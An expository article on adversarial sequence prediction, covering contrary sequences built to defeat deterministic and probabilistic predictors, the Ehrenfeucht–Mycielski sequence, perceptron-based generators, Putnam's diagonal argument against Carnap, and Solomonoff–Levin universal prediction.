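# Sequences built to defeat a predictor, and how predictors can respond

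## The prediction game and its rules

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then show their coins at the same time. The matcher keeps both coins if they match, and the mismatcher keeps both if they differ. A player with a fixed habit, such as always playing heads, risks losing once the opponent notices it.

When the game is played over many rounds and both players can study the earlier ones, it becomes a contest between a player trying to predict and a player trying to be unpredictable. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied versions of this game since the 1960s. They ask how to build a sequence of symbols that a given predictor gets wrong, and how the predictor can respond. The answers also bear on the philosophical idea that knowing how something works amounts to being able to predict what it will do.

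*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces the set-up to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who described it informally in order to prove that unpredictability is innate to humans. Lewis and Richardson used the same model to refute him. Dowe and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff later independently arrived at a version in which the opponent has no choices, because the next symbol is always the reverse of the guess.

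### Rounds, symbols and players

The general game uses two symbols, 0 and 1, and runs in rounds. In each round, the predictor gives an answer about the next symbol based on the symbols so far, and the adversary chooses that symbol. Both the answer and the symbol then become public and join the history. A predictor is therefore a function that takes any finite string of symbols, including the empty string, and returns an answer about the next one. The adversary, also called an evader, an avoider or a demon, chooses the symbols to make the predictor err.

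Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* defines both players as programs. The predictor p guesses the next symbol from the evader's past symbols, y₍ₙ₊₁₎ = p(x₁…xₙ), and the evader e produces its next symbol from the predictor's past guesses, x₍ₙ₊₁₎ = e(y₁…yₙ). The predictor wins the round if its guess matches the evader's symbol. An evader that ignores the guesses produces a fixed sequence, so the ordinary task of continuing a fixed sequence is a special case of the game.

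In this form the game is symmetrical. Hibbard points out that reversing every output of a predictor turns it into an evader, and a matching change turns its opponent into a predictor, with wins and losses carried over. Since the scoring rule favours neither side, any lasting advantage must come from what one side can observe or how much it can compute.

Some versions of the game give the predictor information beyond the history, which is all it has in the basic game. In the protocol of *Competing with Markov prediction strategies*, a player named Reality announces a signal, Predictor announces a prediction, and Reality then announces the outcome. Predictor is like a forecaster who reads the barometer before giving the chance of rain.

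### What the predictor may answer

The simplest answer a predictor can give is a guess of 0 or 1. *Mechanical Turkeys* (Belot 2025) calls a machine that answers this way an "extrapolator".

A predictor may instead give a probability, say 0.7 that the next symbol is a 1. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines predictors as functions from finite binary strings to probability distributions over the next symbol. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) treats a definite guess as the extreme case in which the probability is 0 or 1. A predictor can also turn a forecast into a guess by picking the more likely symbol, with some convention for ties at one half.

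The predictor may also give no answer, either because it passes or because it never finishes computing. When a weather service announces "no forecast today", everyone can see that it has passed, and the game goes on. But a program that is still computing may answer in a minute or never, and an onlooker has no general method for telling which. How to score a missing answer is a matter of convention. Belot counts each one as a failure and allows a successful learner only finitely many of them.

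### What the adversary may see

Adversaries differ in how much they know when they choose a symbol. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence before the first round. An adaptive adversary chooses each symbol after seeing the past guesses and outcomes but before seeing the current guess. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define both for a game of probability forecasts. An even stronger adversary also knows the current guess, either because the predictor must reveal its guess first or because the adversary runs a copy of the predictor's program on the same history.

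The term "oblivious" is slightly misleading, because the oblivious adversary that Ji and Gu construct knows the forecaster's entire strategy and simulates a full game against the forecaster's average predictions before play begins. The only thing it cannot see is the random draws that the forecaster makes during play.

A small example from computing shows how much an opponent gains by seeing the predictor's choices. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) describes a computer with two memory pages, only one of which fits in the fast cache. In each round an opponent requests a page. If that page is not in the cache, the computer records a miss and picks at random which page to keep. An opponent who can see the pick forces a miss in every round by requesting the other page. Without seeing it, the opponent has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of causing n misses in n rounds, or about one in a thousand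 for ten rounds.

The example also shows that papers use "adaptive" differently. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* calls the opponent who sees the random pick "adaptive", and that pick corresponds to the present forecast. Ji and Gu's adaptive adversary never sees the present forecast, so a guarantee against their adversary may fail completely against one who does.

### Why the last move decides

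Suppose that neither player uses chance. A player who sees the other's coin before turning their own wins every round, regardless of either player's skill or experience. The matcher wins by copying the mismatcher's coin, and the mismatcher wins by turning his the opposite way from hers.

Even when both players move simultaneously, a player who can work out the other's rule in effect moves last. A deterministic predictor's guess in round 50 follows from its rule and the first 49 symbols, so an adversary who knows the rule and can run it can compute the guess before the predictor announces it. The adversary can then always output the symbol that the predictor did not guess, which produces a contrary sequence.

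Even the weakest kind of access is then enough to defeat a deterministic predictor. Ji and Gu write each forecast as a function of the past outcomes and an internal random variable. Without the random variable, the past outcomes fully determine each forecast. The adversary can therefore simulate every round in advance and produce a fixed sequence that makes the predictor wrong every time.

This can fail if the adversary has the rule but cannot run it, because the computation takes too long or never ends. It can also fail if the predictor uses private randomness, random bits that the adversary can neither see nor compute before choosing the symbol, because the rule and history then no longer determine the guess. Game theory allows for such randomness in matching pennies. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, and the one-round game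 has none in which both players make fixed choices. As Brand and Dowe recall, its only equilibrium has both players choose each side of the coin with probability one half.

### Keeping score

The natural measure for flat guesses is the error count, the number of rounds in which the guess was wrong. Dividing it by the total number of rounds gives the error rate. In *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025), the learner tries to keep the error count low and the adversary tries to drive it up.

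There are several standards for long-run success. A predictor is eventually correct on a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors, so that after some round it is always right. A weaker standard is that its error rate tends to zero. Belot illustrates the difference with a predictor that always guesses 0 on a sequence that has a 1 in the first place, the tenth, the hundredth, and so on, and 0s everywhere else. The predictor makes seven errors in the first million rounds. Its error rate tends to zero, but it never stops making errors, so it is not eventually correct. Belot's weakest standard, which he calls better-than-random learning, requires only that the error rate stay below one half by some fixed margin in the long run.

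An error rate may never converge. Suppose the same predictor faces one 0, then two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s, and so on in blocks of doubling length. Its error rate keeps rising to two thirds at the end of each block of 1s and falling to about one third at the end of each block of 0s. Belot's definitions use the highest level to which the rate keeps returning, here two thirds, so this predictor fails even the weakest standard. Brand and Dowe, who want a payoff for every possible match, average the highest and lowest such levels, which gives one half here and makes the match a draw.

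Probability forecasts need a finer measure, because a forecast of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong when a 1 comes up. The usual measure is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. Leshem uses a milder measure, the chance that the predictor would be wrong if it drew its guess at random with the stated probability.

| Probability given to the symbol that occurred | Log loss | Chance of error |
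|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

The measures diverge at the bottom of the table. The chance of error can never exceed 1, while log loss grows without limit as a forecaster becomes more confidently wrong, and becomes infinite if the forecaster gives probability 0 to a symbol that then occurs. Sterkenburg shows that the sum of the log losses over all rounds equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor's forecasts together gave to the whole sequence. For example, four rounds at one half give a total loss of 4, and the probability of any particular string of four fair coin tosses is 1/16, or 2⁻⁴.

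A predictor's total loss means little without a comparison, because some sequences are hard for everyone to predict. Regret is the predictor's total loss minus that of the best strategy in some fixed comparison set. For example, a predictor that always gives 1 a probability of one half loses 100 over 100 rounds that all produce a 1. If the comparison set contains only the strategy that always gives 1 a probability of 0.9, that strategy loses about 15, and the predictor's regret is about 85.

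Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, distinguishes learners who guess the next value from learners who estimate its probability. When a random source produces the symbols, a forecaster can adopt the second goal, and succeeds if the forecasts approach the source's true probabilities. Someone who says one half before every toss of a fair coin succeeds completely by this standard, but still incurs a log loss of 1 per toss.

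### Programs that finish, programs that run on, and simulation

Much of the theory depends on which rules a program can carry out. The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of instructions. A function is computable if some program produces its value after finitely many steps on every input. Leshem gives a simple computable predictor, which guesses 1 if more than half of the symbols in the history are 1s and guesses 0 otherwise. It can count the 1s in one pass through the history, however long the history is. A sequence is computable if some program, given any n, outputs the nth symbol.

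Other programs never finish on some inputs. For example, suppose a predictor counts the symbols seen so far, tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a whole number whose square equals that count, and then guesses 1. After four symbols it stops at 2, but after five it searches for ever. Such a predictor is called partial, while one that answers on every input, like the majority rule, is called total. The predictor in the example is easy to fix by ending the search once the squares exceed the count. But it follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the computation will end.

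An adversary gets a predictor's guess by simulating the predictor. It can do this because a program is a finite text, which another program can take as input. Turing described a universal machine which, given the code number of any machine and an input, carries out that machine's steps on the input. Given the code of the majority rule and the history 1, 1, 0, it outputs 1, as the majority rule would. The square-searcher runs for ever on a history of five symbols, so the universal machine also runs for ever when given its code and that history, as Belot's account of simulation requires. An adversary that waits for a simulated guess can therefore wait for ever and never choose its next symbol.

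### Knowledge as prediction

On a prediction-based account of knowledge, knowing how a process works means being able to say what it will do next. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) proposes a strong version of this idea, that "perhaps knowledge is nothing other than prediction". In its example, to know that "my keys are in my pocket" is to predict that I would feel them if I put my hand in the pocket. The prediction is about a possible future, so a person can know where the keys are without ever reaching for them.

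Other versions are more cautious. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), a paper about language models, borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that knowing something means believing it and having that belief lead to correct and relevant predictions. Here the belief is separate from the predictions, which show its worth. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) considers machines that learn predictions from experience and uses a robot task to argue that accuracy alone cannot settle whether a prediction counts as knowledge.

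In the game, what the process will do next is produce the next symbol, and the account needs one of the standards of success given above. Belot's learners aim to "grasp the pattern" in their data, by which he means eventually predicting every new bit correctly, or at least a large enough share of them.

The account claims both that whoever can predict a process knows how it works and that whoever knows how it works can predict it. One could hold either claim without the other. A sailor with a tide table can predict high water without knowing why the tide rises, which casts doubt on the first claim. Contrary sequences cast doubt on the second, since the rule behind such a sequence can be short and public while the predictor misses every symbol.

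## How a contrary sequence is built

An adversary who can run a deterministic predictor builds a contrary sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, the adversary runs the predictor on the sequence so far, then appends the symbol other than the one it guessed. The adversary doesn't need to know why the predictor guesses as it does, and the method works against any deterministic predictor that always gives an answer.

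The majority rule, for example, predicts whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, or 0 if there is a tie. Before the first round there are no symbols, so the rule predicts 0 and the adversary outputs 1. Now 1 is ahead, so the rule predicts 1 and the adversary outputs 0. The counts are then tied again, so these two rounds repeat forever and produce 101010... The majority rule is wrong in every round, even though the sequence has a simple pattern.

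### The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski sequence

The majority rule is easy to defeat because it ignores the order of the symbols. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1992), in *A Pseudorandom Sequence*, applied the same construction to a predictor that takes the longest block at the end of the history that has also occurred earlier, finds its most recent earlier occurrence, and guesses the symbol that came next there. If no such block exists, it guesses that the last symbol will repeat. This predictor eventually stops making errors on 101010... and any other sequence that settles into a repeating cycle. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski suggest that every learning organism uses some version of the method.

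Their sequence starts with 0 and from then on takes the opposite of the guess. The first twelve symbols come out as follows.

| Round | History | Longest ending that occurred earlier | Guess | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 01001 | 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 010011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
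| 8 | 0100110 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 01001101 | 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 010011010 | 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0100110101 | 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 01001101011 | 011 | 0 | 1 |

In round 9, for example, the history ends in 01, which has occurred twice before. The more recent occurrence is in the fourth and fifth places, and a 1 followed it, so the guess is 1 and the symbol is 0. The majority rule, which this sequence was not built to defeat, gets six of the twelve symbols right.

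Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved that every finite block of 0s and 1s occurs somewhere in the sequence. Their proof uses the fact that the first two occurrences of any block are followed by different symbols. When a block ends the history for the second time, it has only one earlier occurrence, so the predictor guesses the symbol that followed that occurrence, and the next term is the other symbol.

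Suppose some blocks occur only finitely often, and pick a shortest one. Say it is a block B followed by a 1. Since B is shorter, it occurs infinitely often, so we can extend B to the left to get a block C that still occurs infinitely often but is so long that a 1 never follows it. But different symbols follow C's first two occurrences, so one of them is a 1, which is a contradiction.

This proof does not show how long one must wait for a given block. *On the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski sequence* gives a bound on the position by which all blocks of a given length have appeared. The bound is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. According to the paper, this bound may be a gross overestimate.

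Mathematicians have not settled whether the share of 1s in the Ehrenfeucht-Mycielski sequence tends to one half. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski posed the question in 1992, and Krishna (2017), in *Normality of the Ehrenfeucht-Mycielski Sequence*, still describes this "balance conjecture" as unsolved. McConnell proved in 1996 that the long-run share of 1s lies between about 0.02 and 0.98. Sutner narrowed the range to between 0.11 and 0.89 in 2003, and Kieffer and Szpankowski to between 1/4 and 3/4 in *On the Ehrenfeucht-Mycielski Balance Conjecture* (2007).

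In their proof, Kieffer and Szpankowski count the blocks that occur at least twice in the first n symbols. There are about n such blocks, and the number ending in 1 is about the number of 1s in the sequence so far. It is then enough to show that neither the blocks ending in 0 nor those ending in 1 can make up much more than three quarters of the total. Their published summary omits several steps, leaving them to a longer manuscript. Krishna wrote out proofs of most of these steps but could not prove one, although his computations agreed with it. He used the same method to argue that each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 has a long-run share between 1/25 and 8/11, where coin tosses would give 1/4.

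The early symbols are more evenly balanced than fair coin tosses usually are. In a comment printed with the 1992 paper, the statistician I. J. Good counted the 1s in 37 rows of 35 symbols each. Fair coin tosses would produce counts that vary at least as much from row to row 99.87% of the time. Good proposed the name "Gambler's Fallacy sequence" because the rule tends to avoid repeating what happened before, much as a gambler expects red after a run of black.

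### Every pattern of errors occurs exactly once

The contrary sequence is the one that makes every guess wrong. For any deterministic predictor that guesses 0 or 1, exactly one sequence produces each pattern of results, such as "right, wrong, wrong". The predictor's first guess is fixed, so "right" determines the first symbol. That symbol determines the second guess, so "wrong" determines the second symbol, and so on. Over n rounds, the 2ⁿ possible patterns therefore correspond one to one with the 2ⁿ possible sequences.

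For the majority rule over three rounds, the eight sequences divide up like this.

| Errors | Sequences | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 111 | 3 |
| 2 | 011, 100, 110 | 3 |
| 3 | 101 | 1 |

A more sophisticated predictor would move sequences from one row to another, but the numbers in the last column would still be 1, 3, 3, 1. The average over all eight sequences is therefore 1.5 errors in three rounds, the same as guessing by coin toss. Over ten rounds, every deterministic predictor makes two or fewer errors on exactly 56 of the 1,024 sequences and eight or more on another 56, including one sequence on which it is wrong in every round.

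So a predictor can beat chance only where some sequences are more likely than others, and only if it does well on the likely ones. In *Predicting and generating time series by neural networks*, Kinzel concludes that there is no general prediction machine and that an algorithm needs some prior knowledge of the problems it will face. The count does not show that all sequences are equally likely in practice. A forecaster who expects tomorrow's weather to resemble today's does well because weather tends to persist, and would do badly if it tended to reverse.

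### Contradicting a probability forecast

Against a forecaster who gives probabilities, the adversary outputs the symbol with the lower probability, breaking ties by some convention such as outputting 0. That symbol's probability is at most one half, so the forecaster's log loss is at least 1 in every round and at least n over n rounds. Equivalently, the forecasts together give the sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ.

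One simple forecaster adds an imaginary 0 and an imaginary 1 to the symbols seen so far, then uses the share of 1s as the probability that the next symbol is 1. The first forecast is one half, a tie, so the adversary outputs 0. The next forecast gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the adversary outputs 1. The adversary then outputs 0 after another tie, and 1 after a forecast that gives 1 a probability of 2/5. The forecaster gave these four symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Their product is 1/30, so the total log loss is about 4.9 bits, compared with 4 for always forecasting one half. As the sequence continues 0101..., the forecasts get closer to one half and the loss per round falls towards 1 bit.

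On a contrary sequence, a confident forecaster loses much more than one that always says one half. It also does worse on average over all sequences. If both symbols are equally likely, a forecaster that gives one of them a probability of 0.9 loses 0.15 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, an average of about 1.74 bits. A forecaster that always says one half loses exactly 1 bit each time.

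### How complicated the generator must be

H. Zhu and the physicist Wolfgang Kinzel showed in 1998 that the generator of a contrary sequence need be no more complicated than the predictor it defeats. Metzler (2002), in *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation*, describes the generator as an exact copy of the predictor with its output reversed. The copy includes the predictor's learning rule, internal settings and even its random number generator. If the predictor's random numbers come from a program, the copy produces the same ones, but it cannot reproduce private tosses of a real coin, so this method does not defeat a predictor that uses them.

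A computable total predictor therefore has a computable contrary sequence, on which it errs in every round. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* uses this fact as a lemma, and Hilary Putnam's proof that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence uses the same construction.

Zhu and Kinzel also showed that if a predictor does better than chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on another that is no more complicated. The builder of the second sequence runs the predictor on both and chooses each new symbol so that the predictor is wrong on the second exactly when it is right on the first. The program for the second sequence consists of the program for the first, the predictor and a short instruction, so it is longer by a fixed amount however many symbols it prints.

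The majority rule, for example, always guesses 0 on 0001 repeated for ever, and is right 75% of the time. The mirror sequence must therefore make it wrong three times and then right once, over and over. The result is 1011 0011 0011 0011..., which is 0011 repeated with only the first symbol changed. This sequence is about as simple as the original, but the rule is right only 25% of the time on it.

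Zhu and Kinzel's example was a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neural network. It treats the two symbols as +1 and −1, multiplies each of the last N symbols by an adjustable weight, and adds up the products. It predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 if negative. After each round, it raises the weight of every earlier symbol that matched the new one and lowers the other weights.

Suppose the last three symbols are +1, −1, +1 and the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The total is 0.2, so the perceptron guesses +1 and the generator outputs −1. If each weight then changes by 0.1, the new weights are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. The same three symbols would now total −0.1, so the perceptron would guess −1 and the generator would output +1. Metzler, Kinzel and colleagues call the system a "Confused Bit Generator" in *Generation of unpredictable time series by a Neural Network*, because the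 perceptron is always trained on the opposite of its guess.

The system has finitely many states, so the sequence must eventually repeat, but this can take a very long time. In simulations, the average cycle length grew by a factor of about 2.2 with each additional input. A perceptron with fixed weights that outputs its own guesses usually settles into a cycle of fewer than 2N symbols. Kinzel reports that he asked students to type a thousand symbols by hand for a perceptron to predict, and the program mispredicted every symbol in one file. The file's author supervised the group's computer system, knew the program, and had submitted the contrary sequence.

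Metzler argues that the idea can matter when predictors are part of the system they are trying to predict, though he admits it may seem highly artificial. He cites the minority game, in which many players each choose one of two options and those in the smaller group win. If most players' methods favour the same option, most of them choose it and the other option wins, so the players' own predictions produce a sequence of winning options that contradicts them.

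### Contrary and random sequences

A contrary sequence makes one predictor wrong in every round, but other predictors may do well on it. Anyone who knows which predictor it targets can reverse that predictor's guesses and be right every time. By comparison, every computable predictor is wrong about half the time over a long random sequence, such as the results of fair coin tosses.

A sequence built to defeat one predictor can also defeat others, to varying degrees. When Kinzel trained a second perceptron, with different starting weights, on a sequence that contradicted the first, the second was wrong about 78% of the time, compared with 100% for the first and 50% for a coin toss.

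*Antipersistent binary time series* (Metzler) describes a generator that looks at the last N symbols and outputs the opposite of whatever followed the same block last time. For N = 1, the result is 0011 repeated. A predictor that remembers one symbol, and guesses whatever followed that symbol last time, is always wrong. One that remembers two symbols soon learns that 1 follows 00 and 01, and 0 follows 11 and 10, and is then always right. For every N, once the sequence has settled into its cycle, a predictor that remembers N symbols is always wrong, and one that remembers N + 1 can learn to be always right. A predictor that remembers N − 1 symbols does worse than chance and is right only about a third of the time on average.

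A contrary sequence can also look random without being random. Metzler and colleagues counted blocks of eight symbols in the output of a Confused Bit Generator with 50 inputs. Simple blocks such as 00000000 and 01010101 occurred less often than they would in coin tosses. The perceptron learns from such regular patterns, and the generator makes them rarer by outputting the opposite of each guess.

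Schubert (2024), in *Predictability and Randomness*, measures a predictor's success on the first n symbols of a sequence as n + log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gives those symbols. This is 0 for a predictor that always assigns each symbol probability one half, and it grows if the predictor finds a pattern. Schubert shows that a sequence is random exactly when this quantity stays sufficiently low for every effective predictor, roughly one whose probabilities a program can compute or approximate from below.

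By this standard, the contrary sequence of a computable predictor is never random. The predictor it targets scores 0 or less, but a second program can simulate that predictor and give probability 0.9 to the symbol the predictor does not favour. The second program scores about 85 after 100 rounds, and its score keeps rising.

### Contradicting an ideal predictor

Aiming the construction at a predictor that considers every possible program might rule out such simple answers. *An anti-inductive sequence*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, uses an ideal predictor based on the work of Ray Solomonoff. This predictor gives each program that prints a sequence a starting weight of 1/2 to the power of the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. After each symbol, it discards the programs that printed something else and compares the total weight of the remaining programs that would print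 0 next with that of those that would print 1. The next symbol in the sequence is the one with less total weight, or 0 if there is a tie.

The post works out the first three symbols by informal reasoning. With no evidence either way, the first symbol is 0. Printing only 0s is then the simplest continuation, so the second symbol is 1. The history 01 suggests alternation, which would make the next symbol 0, so the third symbol is 1 as well. After 011, this reasoning no longer shows which symbol would have more weight. The answer also depends on the programming language, because program lengths differ between languages.

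In a comment on the post, a reader gives a simpler case that uses whole numbers instead of two symbols. Suppose a predictor fits a polynomial to the terms so far and extends it. For 1, 2, 4 it predicts 7. If each new term is always one more than the prediction, the sequence runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These are the powers of two, which no polynomial generates. Similarly, no program can print a sequence that contradicts every program.

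One reason for this is that the sequence cannot be computed by following its definition. Comparing the weights requires knowing which of the remaining programs will ever print another symbol, and by Turing's result no program can decide that in every case. This alone does not rule out that some quite different program prints the same sequence.

Another comment gives an argument that no program can print the whole sequence. Suppose a program 20 symbols long did. Its weight would be 2⁻²⁰, and the predictor would never discard it. In each round the sequence takes the lighter side, or either side if they tie, so the discarded programs together weigh at least as much as the side containing this one. Each round therefore removes a weight of at least 2⁻²⁰. With a suitable way of writing programs, all the weights add up to no more than 1, so no programs could be left after 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rounds.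 But this program would still be left, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a program of any other length.

Schubert's work leads to the same conclusion for a closely related "universal predictor". The probability this predictor assigns to the first n symbols of a sequence stays above some positive level as n grows if the sequence is computable, and falls to zero otherwise. If a sequence always takes the less likely symbol, its first n symbols have a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the sequence cannot be computable.

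Unlike the contrary sequences of computable predictors, this one also meets Schubert's standard of randomness, because the universal predictor scores no more than 0 on it and no effective predictor can beat the universal one by more than a fixed amount. This limit also applies to a predictor that always forecasts one half, so the universal predictor can lose only a fixed amount more than that predictor does. Since the universal predictor never favours the right symbol, its forecasts must approach one half to keep its losses within the limit. A program could exploit its errors only by working out which symbol it favours in each round, but such a program could also print the sequence, which no program can do.

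## Why no computable predictor learns every computable sequence

A contrary sequence defeats the predictor it targets, but other predictors can learn it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no single program can eventually learn every sequence that a program can print.

In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between two demands on a prediction method. The learning demand is that, on every computable sequence, the probability the method gives to the correct next symbol must eventually stay above one half. The computability demand is that a program can compute the method's probabilities.

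Suppose a method is computable and learns every computable sequence. Its contrary sequence always continues with a symbol to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. Since a program can compute these probabilities, a program can also print the sequence. The method must therefore learn it, which requires its probability for the correct symbol to eventually stay above one half. This is a contradiction, because that probability never exceeds one half.

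The method loses at least 1 bit in every round, while a predictor with the sequence's program built in loses nothing, so the method's regret also grows without limit.

### Carnap's inductive logic

Putnam was attacking the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who worked on the subject from 1942 until his death in 1970. Carnap wanted rules for determining how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, much as deductive logic has rules for determining whether a conclusion follows from its premises. He expressed this "degree of confirmation" as a probability.

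The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains Carnap's approach with four objects and one property. If the property is being red, there are 16 possible arrangements of red and non-red objects. Carnap gave every arrangement a positive probability and required that swapping two objects not change an arrangement's probability. The four arrangements with exactly three red objects must therefore be equally probable.

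One way to meet these requirements is to give a probability of 1/5 to each number of red objects, from none to four, and divide it equally among the arrangements with that number. The probability that all four objects are red is then 1/5, and the probability that only the first three are red is 1/20. So if the first three are red, the fourth is red with probability 4/5. The forecaster that adds an imaginary 0 and an imaginary 1 to the symbols seen so far gives the same probability.

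That forecaster uses the number of 1s but not their places. Putnam put the objects in order and considered the hypothesis that those in prime-numbered places are red. He argued that scientists' existing methods could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must also be able to establish it. If the 1s occur in exactly the prime places, there are 25 of them in the first 100. The forecaster therefore gives a 1 in place 101, which is prime, a probability of only 26/102, or about 0.25. Primes become rarer further on, so its forecasts for later prime places are even lower.

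Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume any order among the objects. He added that he would consider only laws "of finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it, and that no physicist would take the prime-number law seriously.

Carnap's restriction avoids the conflict, at least for laws that fix the next symbol with certainty. A sequence that obeys such a law must eventually repeat, and the predictor Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski used learns every such sequence. But the restriction avoids the conflict by excluding most computable sequences, including the prime-number one.

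Putnam also thought the fault was specific to Carnap's approach. He contrasted that approach with a method in which scientists propose hypotheses and always use the earliest one that the data have not refuted. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the scientists will eventually adopt it and keep using it.

As Sterkenburg points out, following Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, Putnam's method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. If a program supplies them, the whole method is computable, so by Putnam's own proof there is a computable sequence it fails to learn. If no program could supply them, Putnam has given his method help that he denies to Carnap's. Putnam accepted that any method whose predictions depend only on past observations faces the same conflict.

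### Mixing all programs

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff took up the task that Putnam thought impossible. His basic idea was to combine many predictors into one. Each predictor gets a starting weight, and the mixture forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each symbol, the mixture multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

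For example, suppose one predictor always gives 1 a probability of 0.9, another always gives it 0.1, and the mixture starts by weighting them equally. The mixture's first forecast for a 1 is 0.5. If a 1 occurs, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the next forecast is 0.82.

If a predictor has starting weight w in a mixture, the mixture assigns every string at least w times the probability that the predictor does. The mixture's total log loss can therefore exceed that predictor's by at most −log₂ w bits, however long the sequence. If w is 1/1024, this limit is 10 bits. If a member of the mixture correctly predicts every symbol of a sequence with certainty, the mixture's total loss on that sequence is finite, so its probability for the correct symbol must approach 1.

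Averaging the forecasts of the mixture's members gives a much smaller error bound than following whichever hypothesis currently has the most weight. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) compare the two methods in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, assuming that one of the hypotheses is the true source of the data. They measure error as the expected squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, summed over all rounds. If the true source has starting weight w, averaging keeps this total below the natural logarithm of 1/w, while their bound for following the leading hypothesis is 21/w. For a weight of 1/1024, the bounds are about 7 and 21,504, although the leading hypothesis often does much better than its bound.

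A mixture of all computable total predictors would meet Putnam's learning demand, but no program can list exactly these predictors. If one could, a new predictor could take any history of n symbols, run the nth predictor on the list, and predict the opposite. This new predictor would be computable and total, yet it would differ from every predictor on the list.

Solomonoff's solution, which the mathematician Leonid Levin later made rigorous, is to include programs that never finish. One can then list all programs by going through every possible program text in order. The new predictor just described is itself on this list, say in 500th place. Given a history of 500 symbols, it would have to reverse its own guess, so it runs for ever and no contradiction arises.

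In Levin's version, a universal machine reads a stream of coin tosses as its program and prints symbols it can never erase. The probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with it. A program of length L has probability 2⁻ᴸ, the same weight as in the ideal predictor described earlier.

Because some programs stop printing, the probabilities of the two ways to continue a string may add up to less than the probability of the string. Suppose the output has probability 0.10 of beginning with 01, 0.04 of beginning with 010 and 0.05 of beginning with 011. The missing 0.01 is the probability that the machine prints 01 and then nothing more.

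These probabilities are semi-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below. The program tries more and more coin-toss inputs for more and more steps, and raises its estimate whenever it finds another input that produces the string. The estimates converge to the true probability, but nobody can tell in general how far below it they still are, because an input that has not yet produced the string may still do so. For example, the program will eventually confirm that a probability is above 0.3 if it is, but it may never be able to confirm that a probability is below 0.3.

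Levin's universal probability is equivalent to a weighted mixture of all semi-computable probabilities of this kind. It is also semi-computable, so it belongs to the class it mixes, unlike a mixture of all computable total predictors.

This matters if we think of the members as rival predictors rather than as hypotheses about the world. On any sequence, the mixture loses at most a fixed number of bits more than any given rival. "Meta-inductive" defences of induction use the same kind of guarantee. If the mixture also counts as a possible method, it looks like a best possible one.

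### Long runs of 1s

A predictor needs the probability of the next symbol given the history, rather than the probability of a whole string. To forecast a 1, it divides the probability of the history followed by a 1 by the probability of the history. Approximating both numbers from below does not approximate their ratio from below, because the ratio can fall when the estimate of the second number rises. For example, if the estimates are 0.03 and 0.04, the ratio is 0.75. If the second estimate later rises to 0.06 while the first stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.5.

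Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the forecasts are not semi-computable. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If the forecasts were semi-computable, then whenever the predictor gave 1 a probability above one half, a program could confirm this by waiting for the estimate to pass one half.

To build a sequence that defeats the predictor, the adversary searches longer and longer runs of 1s for one after which the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half. It has to check many lengths in parallel, because the estimate for any particular length may never pass one half. The search must succeed, because the sequence 111... is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The adversary then writes out the run it has found, followed by a 0.

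The adversary then searches in the same way for a second run of 1s to put after that 0. This search must succeed too, because the first run followed by a 0 and then only 1s is also a computable sequence. If the first run has three 1s and the second has five, the sequence begins 1110111110. The adversary repeats this process forever.

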